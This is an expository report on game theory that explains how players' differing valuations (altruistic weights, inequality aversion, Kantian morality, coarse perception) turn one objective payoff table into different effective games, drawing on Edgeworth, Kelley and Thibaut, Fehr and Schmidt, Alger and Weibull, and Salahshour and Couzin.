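# Subjective payoffs in game theory: how players who value the same game differently come to play different games

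## The objective game and the game the players see

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. An analyst describes such a situation by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and a number for each player at every possible outcome, called the payoff. In an experiment the payoff is usually a sum of money, and in biology it is a number of offspring. People do not always care only about their own payoff. A player may also want the other to do well or badly, or may dislike getting the smaller share. Two players with the same listed payoffs can therefore want different things, and to predict their choices, an analyst has to work out how each of them values the outcomes.

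### How a payoff table works

The smallest interesting case has two players, here Ann and Ben, with two strategies each. The strategies are conventionally called "cooperate" (C) and "defect" (D), whatever they stand for in the story. Each cell of the payoff table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann: D** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

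Suppose Ann expects Ben to cooperate. She gets 3 if she cooperates and 4 if she defects, so defection is her *best reply*. It is also her best reply if she expects him to defect, because she then gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is therefore *strictly dominant*, meaning that it does better than every alternative whatever the opponent does. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) uses a table with the same numbers to show that uncertainty about the opponent makes no difference. If Ben cooperates with probability p, Ann earns 2p + 2 on average by defecting and 2p + 1 by cooperating, so defection is better by one unit at every value of p.

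A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this table, although both players would be better off at 3, 3. The equilibrium is *pure* because each player picks one strategy for certain. Some games also have *mixed* equilibria, in which the players randomise. Ann will randomise only if both strategies earn her the same on average, so Ben has to cooperate with the probability that leaves her indifferent. Each player's payoffs therefore determine how often the other cooperates. This becomes important when their payoffs differ.

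The table above is *symmetric*, meaning that if Ann and Ben swap moves, they also swap payoffs. Four numbers therefore describe the whole game. R (reward) is the payoff for mutual cooperation, S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and P (punishment) for mutual defection. A player's best reply depends on whether R or T is larger when the other cooperates, and on whether S or P is larger when the other defects. Leaving ties aside, these two comparisons give four kinds of game.

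| Game | Ordering | Example (R, S, T, P) | Best reply to C | Best reply to D | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 1, 4, 2 | D | D | both defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 3, 2, 4, 1 | D | C | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 4, 1, 3, 2 | C | D | both cooperate; both defect |
| Cooperation dominant | R > T and S > P | 4, 2, 3, 1 | C | C | both cooperate |

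Ann and Ben's table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are trapped by a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together. If one hunts the stag alone, that hunter gets nothing, while the other gets a hare. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, use these three games to represent dominance, anti-coordination and coordination games respectively. The game in which cooperation is dominant gets less attention because nothing in it discourages cooperation. It is on the list because a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into it once the players care enough about each other.

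Snowdrift and Stag Hunt each also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with the probability that leaves the opponent indifferent. That probability is (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)], which is one half for both games with the example numbers. The mixed equilibria depend on the sizes of the four payoffs, whereas their order is enough to find the pure ones.

### One table, two players

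Now let the numbers in Ann and Ben's table be dollars. Ann cares only about her own dollars. Ben cares about Ann's as much as his own, and he ranks outcomes by the average of the two sums. Ann's numbers stay as they were and Ben's change:

| | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: C** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Ann: D** | 4, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Defecting while Ann cooperates is now worth 2.5 to Ben instead of 4, because it leaves her with only $1. Cooperating while she defects is now worth 2.5 to him instead of 1, because she gets $4. Cooperation has become dominant for Ben, while defection is still dominant for Ann. In the only equilibrium, Ann defects and gets $4, while Ben cooperates and gets $1. No equilibrium of the dollar table gives them these amounts.

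The new table is no longer symmetric, and it depends on who is playing. Two players like Ben would both cooperate and get $3 each, while two like Ann would both defect and get $2 each. Both effects appear in Salahshour and Couzin's model. It starts only from symmetric games, but the games its players subjectively face are often asymmetric, and one individual plays different games against different opponents.

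The *objective game* consists of the strategies and the payoffs as an outsider records them, in money, points or offspring. A player's *objective payoff* is what she receives in that game, which other authors call material payoff or fitness. A *valuation* is the rule by which a player turns the objective payoffs of an outcome into a *subjective payoff*, the number she tries to maximise. The *effective game* is the pair of subjective payoff tables that two particular players bring to the same objective game. Ann and Ben's objective game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their effective game is the lopsided table above.

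### Earlier versions of the idea

Ben's kind of valuation is older than game theory. In a footnote on bargaining in *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) supposed that the two parties to a contract feel some sympathy for each other. One of them then maximises his own utility plus λ times the other's, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". The other party has a separate coefficient, μ, so Edgeworth already allowed the two to care to different degrees. He concluded that as the coefficients grow, the range of contracts on which the parties might settle narrows towards the contract with the greatest total utility. Ben is the case λ = 1, with dollars in place of utility.

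Using dollars in place of utility makes a difference, because if Ann's utility included Ben's and Ben's included Ann's, neither could be calculated first. Edgeworth avoided this circularity by applying the coefficient to the utility the other party would have without sympathy. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* does the same, with two partial altruists who each want money for themselves and want the co-player to have the satisfaction that money brings. Ben avoids the circularity more simply, by applying the weight to his opponent's objective payoff.

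The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut came closer to the two-table picture in a 1978 book. The handbook chapter *Interdependence theory* (2012) describes the book as a more comprehensive statement of a theory they first set out in 1959. Their *given matrix* contains the outcomes that follow from the surroundings, institutions and each person's needs and skills. Their *effective matrix* contains the outcomes people act on after taking each other's outcomes into account. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) illustrates the difference with a couple whose apartment needs cleaning. The numbers are satisfaction ratings made up for the example, with his first and hers second.

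| Outcome | Given matrix | Effective matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | +3, +5 | +8, +8 |
| He cleans alone | −6, +3 | −5, 0 |
| She cleans alone | +8, +2 | +6, +1 |
| Neither cleans | −1, −5 | +1, −4 |

In the given matrix, he is better off idle whatever she does, and she is better off cleaning whatever he does, so she cleans alone. In the effective matrix, cleaning is still dominant for her, but his best choice now depends on what she does. He is better off cleaning if she cleans (8 against 6) and idle if she does not (1 against −5), so they clean together. Kelley and Thibaut's measure of how far two people's outcomes rise and fall together runs from −1 to +1, and Borden calculates that it rises from 0.16 in the given matrix to 0.61 in the effective one.

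Unlike an objective game, the given matrix already includes his distaste for cleaning, which an outsider could not learn from a record of who cleaned and for how long. It therefore lies between the objective game and the effective one. Kelley held that people actually move from the given matrix to the effective one. Borden also doubted this, and thought the distinction might be better treated as a device for thinking about relationships. A game theorist can leave that question open, since an effective game requires only that the players act on the effective matrix, however they arrived at it.

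### What counts as a payoff

Some game theorists would object to this vocabulary because, in their view, a payoff already includes everything a player cares about. The lopsided table is then Ann and Ben's game, and the table in dollars is only information used to construct it. The economist Ken Binmore is a well-known defender of this view. In his 1994 book *Playing Fair*, as Lehtinen reports, Binmore separates modelling a game, which means writing down its strategies, information and payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. The economist Amartya Sen had argued from people's sympathy for others and their commitments, and Binmore replied that these belong in the payoffs, at the modelling stage.

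The rule is sensible because, without it, anyone could defend or reject a prediction by adding a new motive halfway through the analysis. Under the rule, Ben's cooperation is not evidence against the claim that rational players defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ben is not playing one.

Binmore goes further and derives payoffs from choices. He asks what a player would do if he knew that the opponent had cooperated, and what he would do if he knew that the opponent had defected. In each case, he assigns the larger payoff to the outcome of the action the player would choose. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs should cover every motive but rejects deriving them from choices. Players never get to choose among all of a game's outcomes, so their play cannot reveal how they rank them. He uses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of Darcy deciding whether to propose and Elizabeth deciding whether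 to accept. Darcy prefers one answer to the other, but no choice of his could show it, because Elizabeth gives the answer. Lehtinen also cites Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) for the more general difficulty that defining preferences by choices removes the distinction between them. For effective games, this means that an analyst who wants a valuation to explain how people played needs some evidence for it besides that same play.

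Laboratory experiments give a reason to keep two tables. Experimenters control the rules of play and the money paid at the end, which Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls a "game protocol". Weibull agrees with Binmore that payoffs represent preferences, but he objects that experimenters seldom find out what their subjects' preferences are, and so do not know which game they have set up.

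He uses a small bargaining protocol to show how much this leaves open. A proposer offers either an equal split or a 90/10 split in her own favour, and the responder can refuse only the 90/10 split, in which case both get nothing. The possible outcomes are an equal split, an accepted 90/10 split and a refused 90/10 split. Each player can rank these outcomes in six ways if there are no ties, so the same protocol can produce 36 different games. If both players care only about money, a proposer who looks ahead offers 90/10 and the responder accepts. But suppose the responder would rather refuse 90/10 than accept it, as experiments suggest many people would. A proposer who knows this, and cares only about money herself, should offer the equal split. Early experimenters took generous offers as a failure of the theory's prediction, but the theory predicts a generous offer for this pair of players.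 Weibull argues that such experiments reject a set of assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge taken together.

Binmore and Weibull largely agree on what a payoff is, but they disagree about whether it is worth trying to write down the second table. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) grants that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and a few will make large ones. He also points out that a utility function with enough parameters can fit any behaviour, so the fit is worth little unless the function also predicts play in new situations, and he knows of no case where one has. Whether such a function can predict play is a question of evidence, which a definition cannot settle. Binmore still needs a name for the table in dollars, though, since he says that most experienced players in the experiments end up close to a Nash equilibrium "in monetary payoffs".

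Evolutionary work needs both tables more urgently. The players in Salahshour and Couzin's model choose by their subjective payoffs but reproduce according to their objective ones. With only one table, nobody could ask whether caring about an opponent helps or harms the player who cares. This report therefore keeps the terms objective game and effective game separate from here on. *Mutual support in games* also distinguishes "objective payoffs", such as money, from utilities that take account of other players. A reader who prefers Binmore's usage can substitute "the game" for "the effective game" and Weibull's "game protocol" for "the objective game" without changing any equilibrium.

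The definition of a valuation lets a player respond only to the objective payoffs of an outcome, but people respond to more than that. Weibull observes that a person may turn down money on learning that it is stolen, and he cites experiments in which responders judge an offer by what else the proposer could have offered. Binmore reports that no preference over the two players' money alone can fit the data from his experiments on two-stage bargaining. In both sets of experiments, players react to something the other has already done. This limitation probably matters less in games like Ann and Ben's, where the two choose once and at the same time, though even there a player may already hold a grudge.

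## Choosing how each player values the outcomes

Ben valued an outcome at the average of the two players' dollars. Other rules would have turned the same dollars into different games, so an analyst has to choose a rule before solving the game. The rules are easy to compare on the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table below, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector.

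| | Other: C | Other: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players who make the same choice in this game get the same payoff, so someone who cares about the other player, or about equal shares, still values mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1. These concerns change only how the player values the other two outcomes, where the defector gets 5 (T) and the cooperator gets nothing (S). The player's values for S and T therefore determine which game they see.

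### A fixed weight on the other's payoff

The simplest valuation is a weighted average:

U = (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × other's payoff

Ann's weight is 0 and Ben's is 1/2. To a player with weight δ, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5δ instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector is worth 5δ instead of 0. This player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 5δ, which means δ > 0.4, and with a defector if 5δ > 1, which means δ > 0.2. In symbols, the thresholds are (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S). Salahshour and Couzin use them to sort the players in their model.

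With the payoffs in this table, a player with a weight below 0.2 always defects, and one with a weight above 0.4 always cooperates. At 0.3, S becomes 1.5 and T becomes 3.5, which is the Snowdrift ordering. The player then cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, so Salahshour and Couzin call her a *conditional defector*. She does this because cooperating with a defector lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers hers by 2 and raises the other's by only 3.

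This reverses in tables where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Players in the middle range are then *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Ann and Ben's dollar table, both gains are 1, so both thresholds are 1/3 and there is no middle range.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, writes the same valuation as own payoff + α × other's payoff. The thresholds for α on this table are 1/4 and 2/3, the amounts just calculated that a player gives up per unit of help. Since α = δ/(1 − δ), a player with α = 2/3 is as generous as one with δ = 0.4.

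A negative weight represents spite. At δ = −0.2, exploiting a cooperator is worth 6 and cooperating with a defector is worth −1, so the Prisoner's Dilemma remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Spite matters more in games where a selfish player would sometimes cooperate. In the earlier Snowdrift example (R, S, T, P = 3, 2, 4, 1), shovelling alone is worth 2 + 2δ and staying stuck is worth 1, so a driver with δ below −0.5 would rather stay stuck than clear the road for someone else, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt example also becomes one when δ is below −0.5, because a hunter would then rather desert a partner who is hunting the stag.

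The linear weight is popular because it has only one parameter, and Hashidate chose it for that reason. Its weakness is that a dollar for the other player counts the same however much either player already has. Handing over a dollar changes the giver's subjective payoff by 2δ − 1, so she should give away everything or nothing. The linear weight also cannot explain why some people both give generously and refuse low offers. In the *ultimatum game*, a freer version of Weibull's bargaining protocol, the proposer can offer any share s of a sum, here set to 1, and the responder can refuse any offer, which leaves both with nothing. Refusing is better only if (1 − δ)s + δ(1 − s) is negative, which is impossible for any δ from 0 to 1. A negative, spiteful weight explains refusals but not gifts. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, cite experiments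 that found people who give generously and refuse low offers, alongside others who refuse low offers and give little.

One way to fix the model is to let the weight a player puts on the opponent's payoff depend on the opponent, as the economist David Levine does. Another is to let it depend on which player has more.

### Disliking unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, suppose that people dislike inequality between themselves and others. With two players, the formula is

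U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

Here α is the dislike of being behind and β is the dislike of being ahead. This α is unrelated to Hashidate's. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1 she would throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible, so they require β < 1. They also require α ≥ β, because people asked to rank outcomes minded being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt think some people are like that. They exclude negative values of β, even though they believe that some people enjoy being ahead, because such people would hardly affect the results of the games they study.

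The formula is closely related to the linear weight. A player puts a weight of β on the other's payoff when she is ahead, which makes her altruistic, and a weight of −α on it when she is behind, which makes her spiteful.

Exploiting a cooperator is therefore worth 5 − 5β, and the player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β > 0.4, the same threshold as before. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, which can never exceed 1. An inequality-averse player with β above 0.4 is thus a conditional cooperator and faces a Stag Hunt. (Strictly, the Stag Hunt ordering holds up to β = 0.8. Above that she values exploiting someone below mutual defection, but her best replies stay the same.)

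Although α does not affect these best replies, it affects how much trust a player needs to cooperate. If β = 0.5, she gains 0.5 by cooperating against a cooperator and loses 1 + 5α by cooperating against a defector. With α = 0.5, she should cooperate only if she thinks the probability that the other player will cooperate is above 7/8. With α = 1, the threshold rises to 12/13. People who hate being exploited may therefore seldom cooperate, even if they are very willing to.

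The main argument for this valuation is that it fits experiments with very different results. Under it, a responder in the ultimatum game refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is one third when α = 1, and responders in experiments do often reject low offers. In experimental markets where several proposers compete, people behave as if they were selfish. Fehr and Schmidt show that inequality-averse people would do the same, since no single proposer can secure an equal outcome by offering less.

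The formula does worse in the *dictator game*, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say. It predicts that the divider gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above 0.5. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent of dividers gave something in between. They point out that the formula could account for this if the dislike of being ahead grew faster than the lead. A harder problem is that the formula counts only outcomes. When a random device made the offers in an ultimatum game, responders accepted lower shares than when a person had chosen them. The formula cannot explain that difference unless α changes. It also implies that people resent another player's good fortune even when it does them no harm. With α = 1, a player who gets 3 values the outcome at 3 if the other player also gets 3, but at 1 if the other gets 5.

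### Asking what would happen if both did the same

A person may also cooperate without thinking about the other's payoff at all, because she asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, express this as

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the objective payoff from playing x against y, and κ, from 0 to 1, is the player's degree of morality. The last term is what she would get if the other copied her strategy. This stretches the definition of a valuation, since that payoff belongs to an outcome that may never happen.

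Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ to her, because she gets 5 but would get 1 if both defected. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if κ > 1/2. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3κ, because she gets 0 but would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is worth 1, so she prefers to cooperate with a defector if κ > 1/3. When κ is between 1/3 and 1/2, she defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector, which are the best replies in the Snowdrift game.

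At these values of κ her choices match those of an altruist with a moderate δ, but her motive is different, and in other games it leads to different choices. Alger and Weibull give an example that the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. Everyone in a certain country always plays the first of two strategies, and they get 0.5 each when they play each other. Anyone who plays the second strategy against them gets 1 and gives them 2. If both players chose the second, both would get 0. A selfish visitor plays the second strategy, as does one who maximises the sum of payoffs. A moral visitor with κ = 1 plays the first strategy 60 per cent of the time, because that gives the highest payoff if both players do the same. The locals then average 1.1, less than the 2 they would get with a selfish visitor.

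The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 apply to players who must pick one strategy without randomising. If both players toss a coin between C and D, each of the four cells is equally likely and the average payoff is 2.25, compared with 2 for the average of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A moral player therefore sees some extra value in mixing, which a table of four numbers leaves out. When two players with the same κ can randomise, Alger and Weibull's formulas give some cooperation from κ = 1/4 and full cooperation only from κ = 2/3. At κ = 0.4, each cooperates with probability 3/7.

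The main theoretical argument for this valuation is that it can survive selection even when players cannot see each other's preferences. It also has laboratory support. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) recorded the choices and expectations of 136 people in 18 games. Most behaved as if they held this valuation to some degree, usually together with a dislike of being ahead or behind.

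"Doing the same" has a clear meaning only in a symmetric game, and a proposer and a responder have different choices to make. Van Leeuwen and Alger address this problem by telling people that a lottery will decide who moves first, so each person's strategy covers both roles. Outside the laboratory, an analyst has to assume that people imagine such a lottery.

Since people seem to have several motives at once, van Leeuwen and Alger put them into a single formula. Motives that are too weak to change a player's behavior separately can change it together. For example, neither a player's dislike of inequality (α = β = 0.2) nor her morality (κ = 0.3) would be enough on its own to make her cooperate with anyone. Together they reduce the value of exploiting a cooperator to 2.8, which is less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector is worth −0.1, which is still less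 than she gets by defecting too, so she plays a Stag Hunt. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that in the ultimatum game only a dislike of being behind makes a player refuse positive offers, but if that dislike is mild, morality raises the share she insists on.

### Misreading the payoffs

A player may also see a different game because she is wrong about the payoffs. If Ann, who is selfish, thinks the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is less than 3, she sees a Stag Hunt. If she is right about that payoff but thinks the payoff for cooperating with a defector is more than 1, she sees a Snowdrift game. Mistakes about payoffs can make a player see any game.

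Coarse perception is more limited. *Coarse-Grained Games* (Izumo, 2025) models players who cannot tell similar payoffs apart. Such a player sorts payoffs into intervals, or "grains", and treats everything in a grain as equal. She still needs a number to act on, and Izumo suggests the midpoint of the interval, assuming that a player with no further information should regard every value in it as equally likely. In Izumo's example, zero has its own grain and the other grains are two units wide. Applied to this table, those grains have midpoints of 0, 1, 3 and 5, so the player would see the same payoffs as before.

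If one grain widens to run from 2 to 6, both 3 and 5 become 4, and the player no longer sees any gain from exploiting a cooperator. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium for two such players, though a fragile one, since neither would lose anything by defecting. If 0 and 1 share a grain instead, she no longer sees being exploited as worse than mutual defection. Coarse perception can remove her reason to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cannot make her strictly prefer to cooperate, because a higher payoff never falls into a lower grain.

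The rows below show the result of applying one or two settings of each valuation to the same payoff table. The homo moralis rows apply to players who do not randomise.

| Valuation | R | S | T | P | Game the player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Linear, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Snowdrift |
| Linear, δ = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |
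| Spite, δ = −0.2 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Inequality aversion, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 3 | −5 | 2.5 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
| Homo moralis, κ = 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1 | Snowdrift |
| Homo moralis, κ = 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |
| Coarse, one grain from 2 to 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Indifferent against a cooperator; defects against a defector |

### A taste or a mistake?

Suppose Ann misreads the table and thinks that S is 1.5 and T is 3.5. Those are the subjective payoffs of someone who reads the table correctly and has a weight of 0.3. The two will make the same choices, so nobody could tell from a single round whether someone cares about the other player or has misread the table.

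The formula for homo moralis can also describe a selfish player who believes that, with probability κ, her opponent will do whatever she does. Her expected payoff is then (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x). Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe accept this as one reading of the formula. People may overestimate how similar others are to themselves, or may half-believe that their own choice influences the other's. Van Leeuwen and Alger treat such beliefs as separate from morality. So do Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), who call κ "a preference parameter, not a belief" in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*.

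Learning should separate players who are confused from players who care. Once Ann sees the correct payoffs she will defect, while a player who cares has no misunderstanding to correct. Likewise, someone who believes that others copy her will find, after enough rounds, that they do not. But players also learn how others behave, which can change their choices without changing their valuations. The inequality-averse player in the table above cooperates only if she is more than 92 per cent sure that the other will, so she will stop after meeting a few defectors. Falling cooperation in a repeated experiment is therefore poor evidence that the early cooperators were confused. Alger and Weibull expect many moral players to drift towards selfish behaviour in long sessions with random partners. A better test would correct players' understanding of the payoffs without changing their expectations about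 one another.

The distinction also matters for judging whether a player is better off. When a player with δ = 0.3 cooperates with a defector, she gets 0 instead of 1, but she gains by her own standard because she values the outcome at 1.5. Ann makes the same choice because she misread the table, so she has simply lost a dollar and would benefit from being corrected.

Fosgerau and Weibull have to settle this question to work out how to tax polluting goods when consumers are moral. Their planner counts the moral part of people's utility, but evaluates it at the true environmental costs, not at what people believe those costs to be. Suppose consumers have κ = 0.5, know only that the average good does 4 units of damage, and do not know that the government returns the tax revenue to them. They will treat a good that does 1 unit of damage as if it did 4, and on moral grounds will buy it only if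 it is worth at least 2 units more to them than its price. The best policy is to subsidise that good by 1, so that they buy it exactly when it is worth at least its production cost plus the 1 unit of damage it does.

Coarse perception is hard to classify. Izumo insists that it is neither misunderstanding nor misperception, and gives the example of a teacher who marks both 91 and 92 as "excellent" to save trouble. That seems right for the teacher, who knows the difference and has decided to ignore it, but less so for a player who takes a payoff of 3 over one of 5 and would be annoyed to find out. One possible test is whether she would choose differently after seeing the exact figures.

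The literature does not always distinguish players' preferences from their mistakes about payoffs. Salahshour and Couzin describe their altruists both as having a "distorted" perception of payoffs and as caring about others. This does not affect the results of their model, because a player who cares about others leaves the same number of offspring as one who misperceives the payoffs, provided their subjective payoffs are the same. But a reader who takes "distorted" literally would expect the altruism to vanish once the players learn the true payoffs.

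### Errors in using the formulas

Multiplying all of a player's subjective payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes her choices. Alger and Weibull note that doing the same to both players' objective payoffs doesn't affect homo moralis either. Comparing numbers from different formulas is misleading. On this table, for example, 0.45 is enough to make a player cooperate with a cooperator if it is her δ or her β, but not if it is her κ.

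Giving one player an extra 6 whatever happens can change the game, depending on how she values the outcomes. It does not affect the choices of a selfish player or a player with a linear weight. But an inequality-averse player with the extra 6 is ahead in every cell. With β = 0.5, she values mutual cooperation at 6, exploiting a cooperator at 5.5, cooperating with a defector at 5.5 and mutual defection at 4. Her Stag Hunt has become a game in which cooperation is dominant. An analyst who uses this valuation must therefore decide which income the players compare.

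It is also easy to assign one player's weight to the other. Hashidate reports that an earlier draft of his paper did this in its main payoff table. The mistake would have no effect in a game between identical players, but between Ann and Ben it would make the wrong player generous.

A result from one game may not hold in another, though it is tempting to assume it does. Someone with a weight of 0.3 is a conditional defector on this table but always defects in Ann and Ben's dollar table, where both thresholds are 1/3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Hashidate uses, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, the same person is a conditional cooperator, because the thresholds are 0.25 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.5 for cooperating with a defector. "Conditional cooperator" therefore describes a person in a particular game, and only the weight itself might carry over to other games.

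The evidence is mixed on whether even the weight carries over from one game to another. Hashidate cites experiments by Morten Hedegaard and colleagues in which people's preferences over distributions stayed stable across games and over time. Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of α and β to fit the ultimatum game and then applied it to other games, which is the sort of test Binmore asked for. In one typical game, four people decide how much to pay into a common fund that returns half of each contribution to every member. By their figures, only 2.56 per cent of groups could sustain any contributions, so almost everyone should have given nothing. In the final rounds of such experiments, 73 per cent of people gave nothing. When players could also punish one another, 61.1 per cent of groups could sustain full cooperation according to the model, and about 80 per cent of people cooperated fully in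 the experiments. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the test is crude, and the predictions match the direction of the results more clearly than the amounts.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe had a similar experience with weights estimated from van Leeuwen and Alger's data. They predicted smaller gifts and refusals than earlier experiments had found, especially refusals, so they treat the exercise as mainly qualitative. Fehr and Schmidt also think people probably mind inequality differently with a friend than with a stranger in a business deal. An analyst who borrows a weight from an experiment should at least check that the new players' relationship is similar to that of the original participants.

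## Building the game for each pair of players

An effective game has two payoff tables, one for each player, so building it requires both players' valuations. The model that Salahshour and Couzin published in *Physical Review Research* in September 2025 is simple enough to build by hand, because its players differ only in their weight δ. They all face the same symmetric objective game, know one another's weights, and play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting effective game.

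The objective game below is the Prisoner's Dilemma used to compare valuations, with R raised from 3 to 4.5. The other payoffs are still T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | Other: C | Other: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: C** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 5 |
| **Player: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### From a weight to a table

As before, a weight of δ leaves R and P as they are. In the other two outcomes one player gets T and the other gets S, so

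subjective T = (1 − δ)T + δS = T − δ(T − S)

subjective S = (1 − δ)S + δT = S + δ(T − S)

Caring about the opponent lowers the subjective payoff from exploiting a cooperator by δ(T − S) and raises the subjective payoff from cooperating with a defector by the same amount. The two payoffs so adjusted always add up to T + S, which can be used to check the arithmetic. In the example, the amount is 5δ and the sum is 5.

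Cooperating with a cooperator is better if R exceeds the subjective T, and cooperating with a defector is better if the subjective S exceeds P. Solving for δ gives the two thresholds already used to compare valuations, now with names:

δ > δ_C = (T − R)/(T − S), to cooperate with a cooperator

δ > δ_D = (P − S)/(T − S), to cooperate with a defector

The subscript shows the opponent's choice. In the example, δ_C is 0.5/5 = 0.1 and δ_D is 1/5 = 0.2. A player whose weight equals a threshold is indifferent.

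Salahshour and Couzin's preprint contains two errors. At one point it prints the second condition as δ < δ_D, although it defines the types with the correct inequality. Its methods section also gives Snowdrift games the condition for Stag Hunts, δ_C < 0 < δ_D, but the table in the main text is correct.

### Greed and fear

The numerators of the two thresholds have names in the literature on social dilemmas. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" for T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and "fear" for P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both words refer only to these payoff differences, not to players' feelings.

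The weight δ lowers greed and fear by the same amount, δ(T − S). In the example, greed starts at 0.5 and fear at 1, and every 0.1 of weight lowers each by 0.5. At δ = 0.1 greed reaches zero, and the player no longer wants to exploit a cooperator. At δ = 0.2 fear does too, and she would cooperate even with a defector. Each player belongs to one of four types, depending on whether she still has greed, fear, both or neither.

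| Type | Greed left | Fear left | Weight | Game the player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | yes | yes | below both thresholds | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Conditional cooperator | no | yes | above δ_C, below δ_D | Stag Hunt |
| Conditional defector | yes | no | above δ_D, below δ_C | Snowdrift |
| Unconditional cooperator | no | no | above both thresholds | Cooperation dominant |

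No single game can have both conditional types. If greed falls to zero first, the players in the middle are conditional cooperators, and if fear does, they are conditional defectors. Salahshour and Couzin list all four types for the Prisoner's Dilemma because fear is greater than greed in some Prisoner's Dilemmas and smaller in others.

Conditional cooperators exist only if fear exceeds greed, meaning P − S > T − R, or equivalently R + P > T + S. The two players' payoffs total 2R if both cooperate, 2P if both defect, and T + S if they choose differently. The average of the first two totals is R + P, so conditional cooperators exist only in games where pairs do better, on average, by making the same choice than by making different ones. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, this requires R > 4. The game with R = 4.5 meets the condition (5.5 against 5), but the version with R = 3 does not (4 against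 5), which is why a player with a weight of 0.3 was a conditional defector there. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation evolves only when R + P exceeds T + S.

If greed and fear are equal, they reach zero at the same weight, so no fixed weight makes a player a conditional cooperator. This happens in the *Donation Game*, one of the main examples in *Asymmetric evolutionary games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015). A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Greed and fear both equal c, and both thresholds are c/(b + c). Ann and Ben's original dollar table is a Donation Game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus $2 for each player regardless of what they choose. Many textbook Prisoner's Dilemmas also have this form.

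*Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) models something similar in larger groups, using a public goods game in which each player has her own perception of the cost and benefit of contributing. The difference between contributing and not contributing is the same to her whatever the others do. She contributes if the perceived benefit exceeds the perceived cost, and learning about her groupmates would not change that. Players can therefore perceive the game very differently without any of them becoming a conditional cooperator. Conditional players appear only after Salahshour lets individuals adjust their perceptions towards those of their group.

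### Which types each game allows

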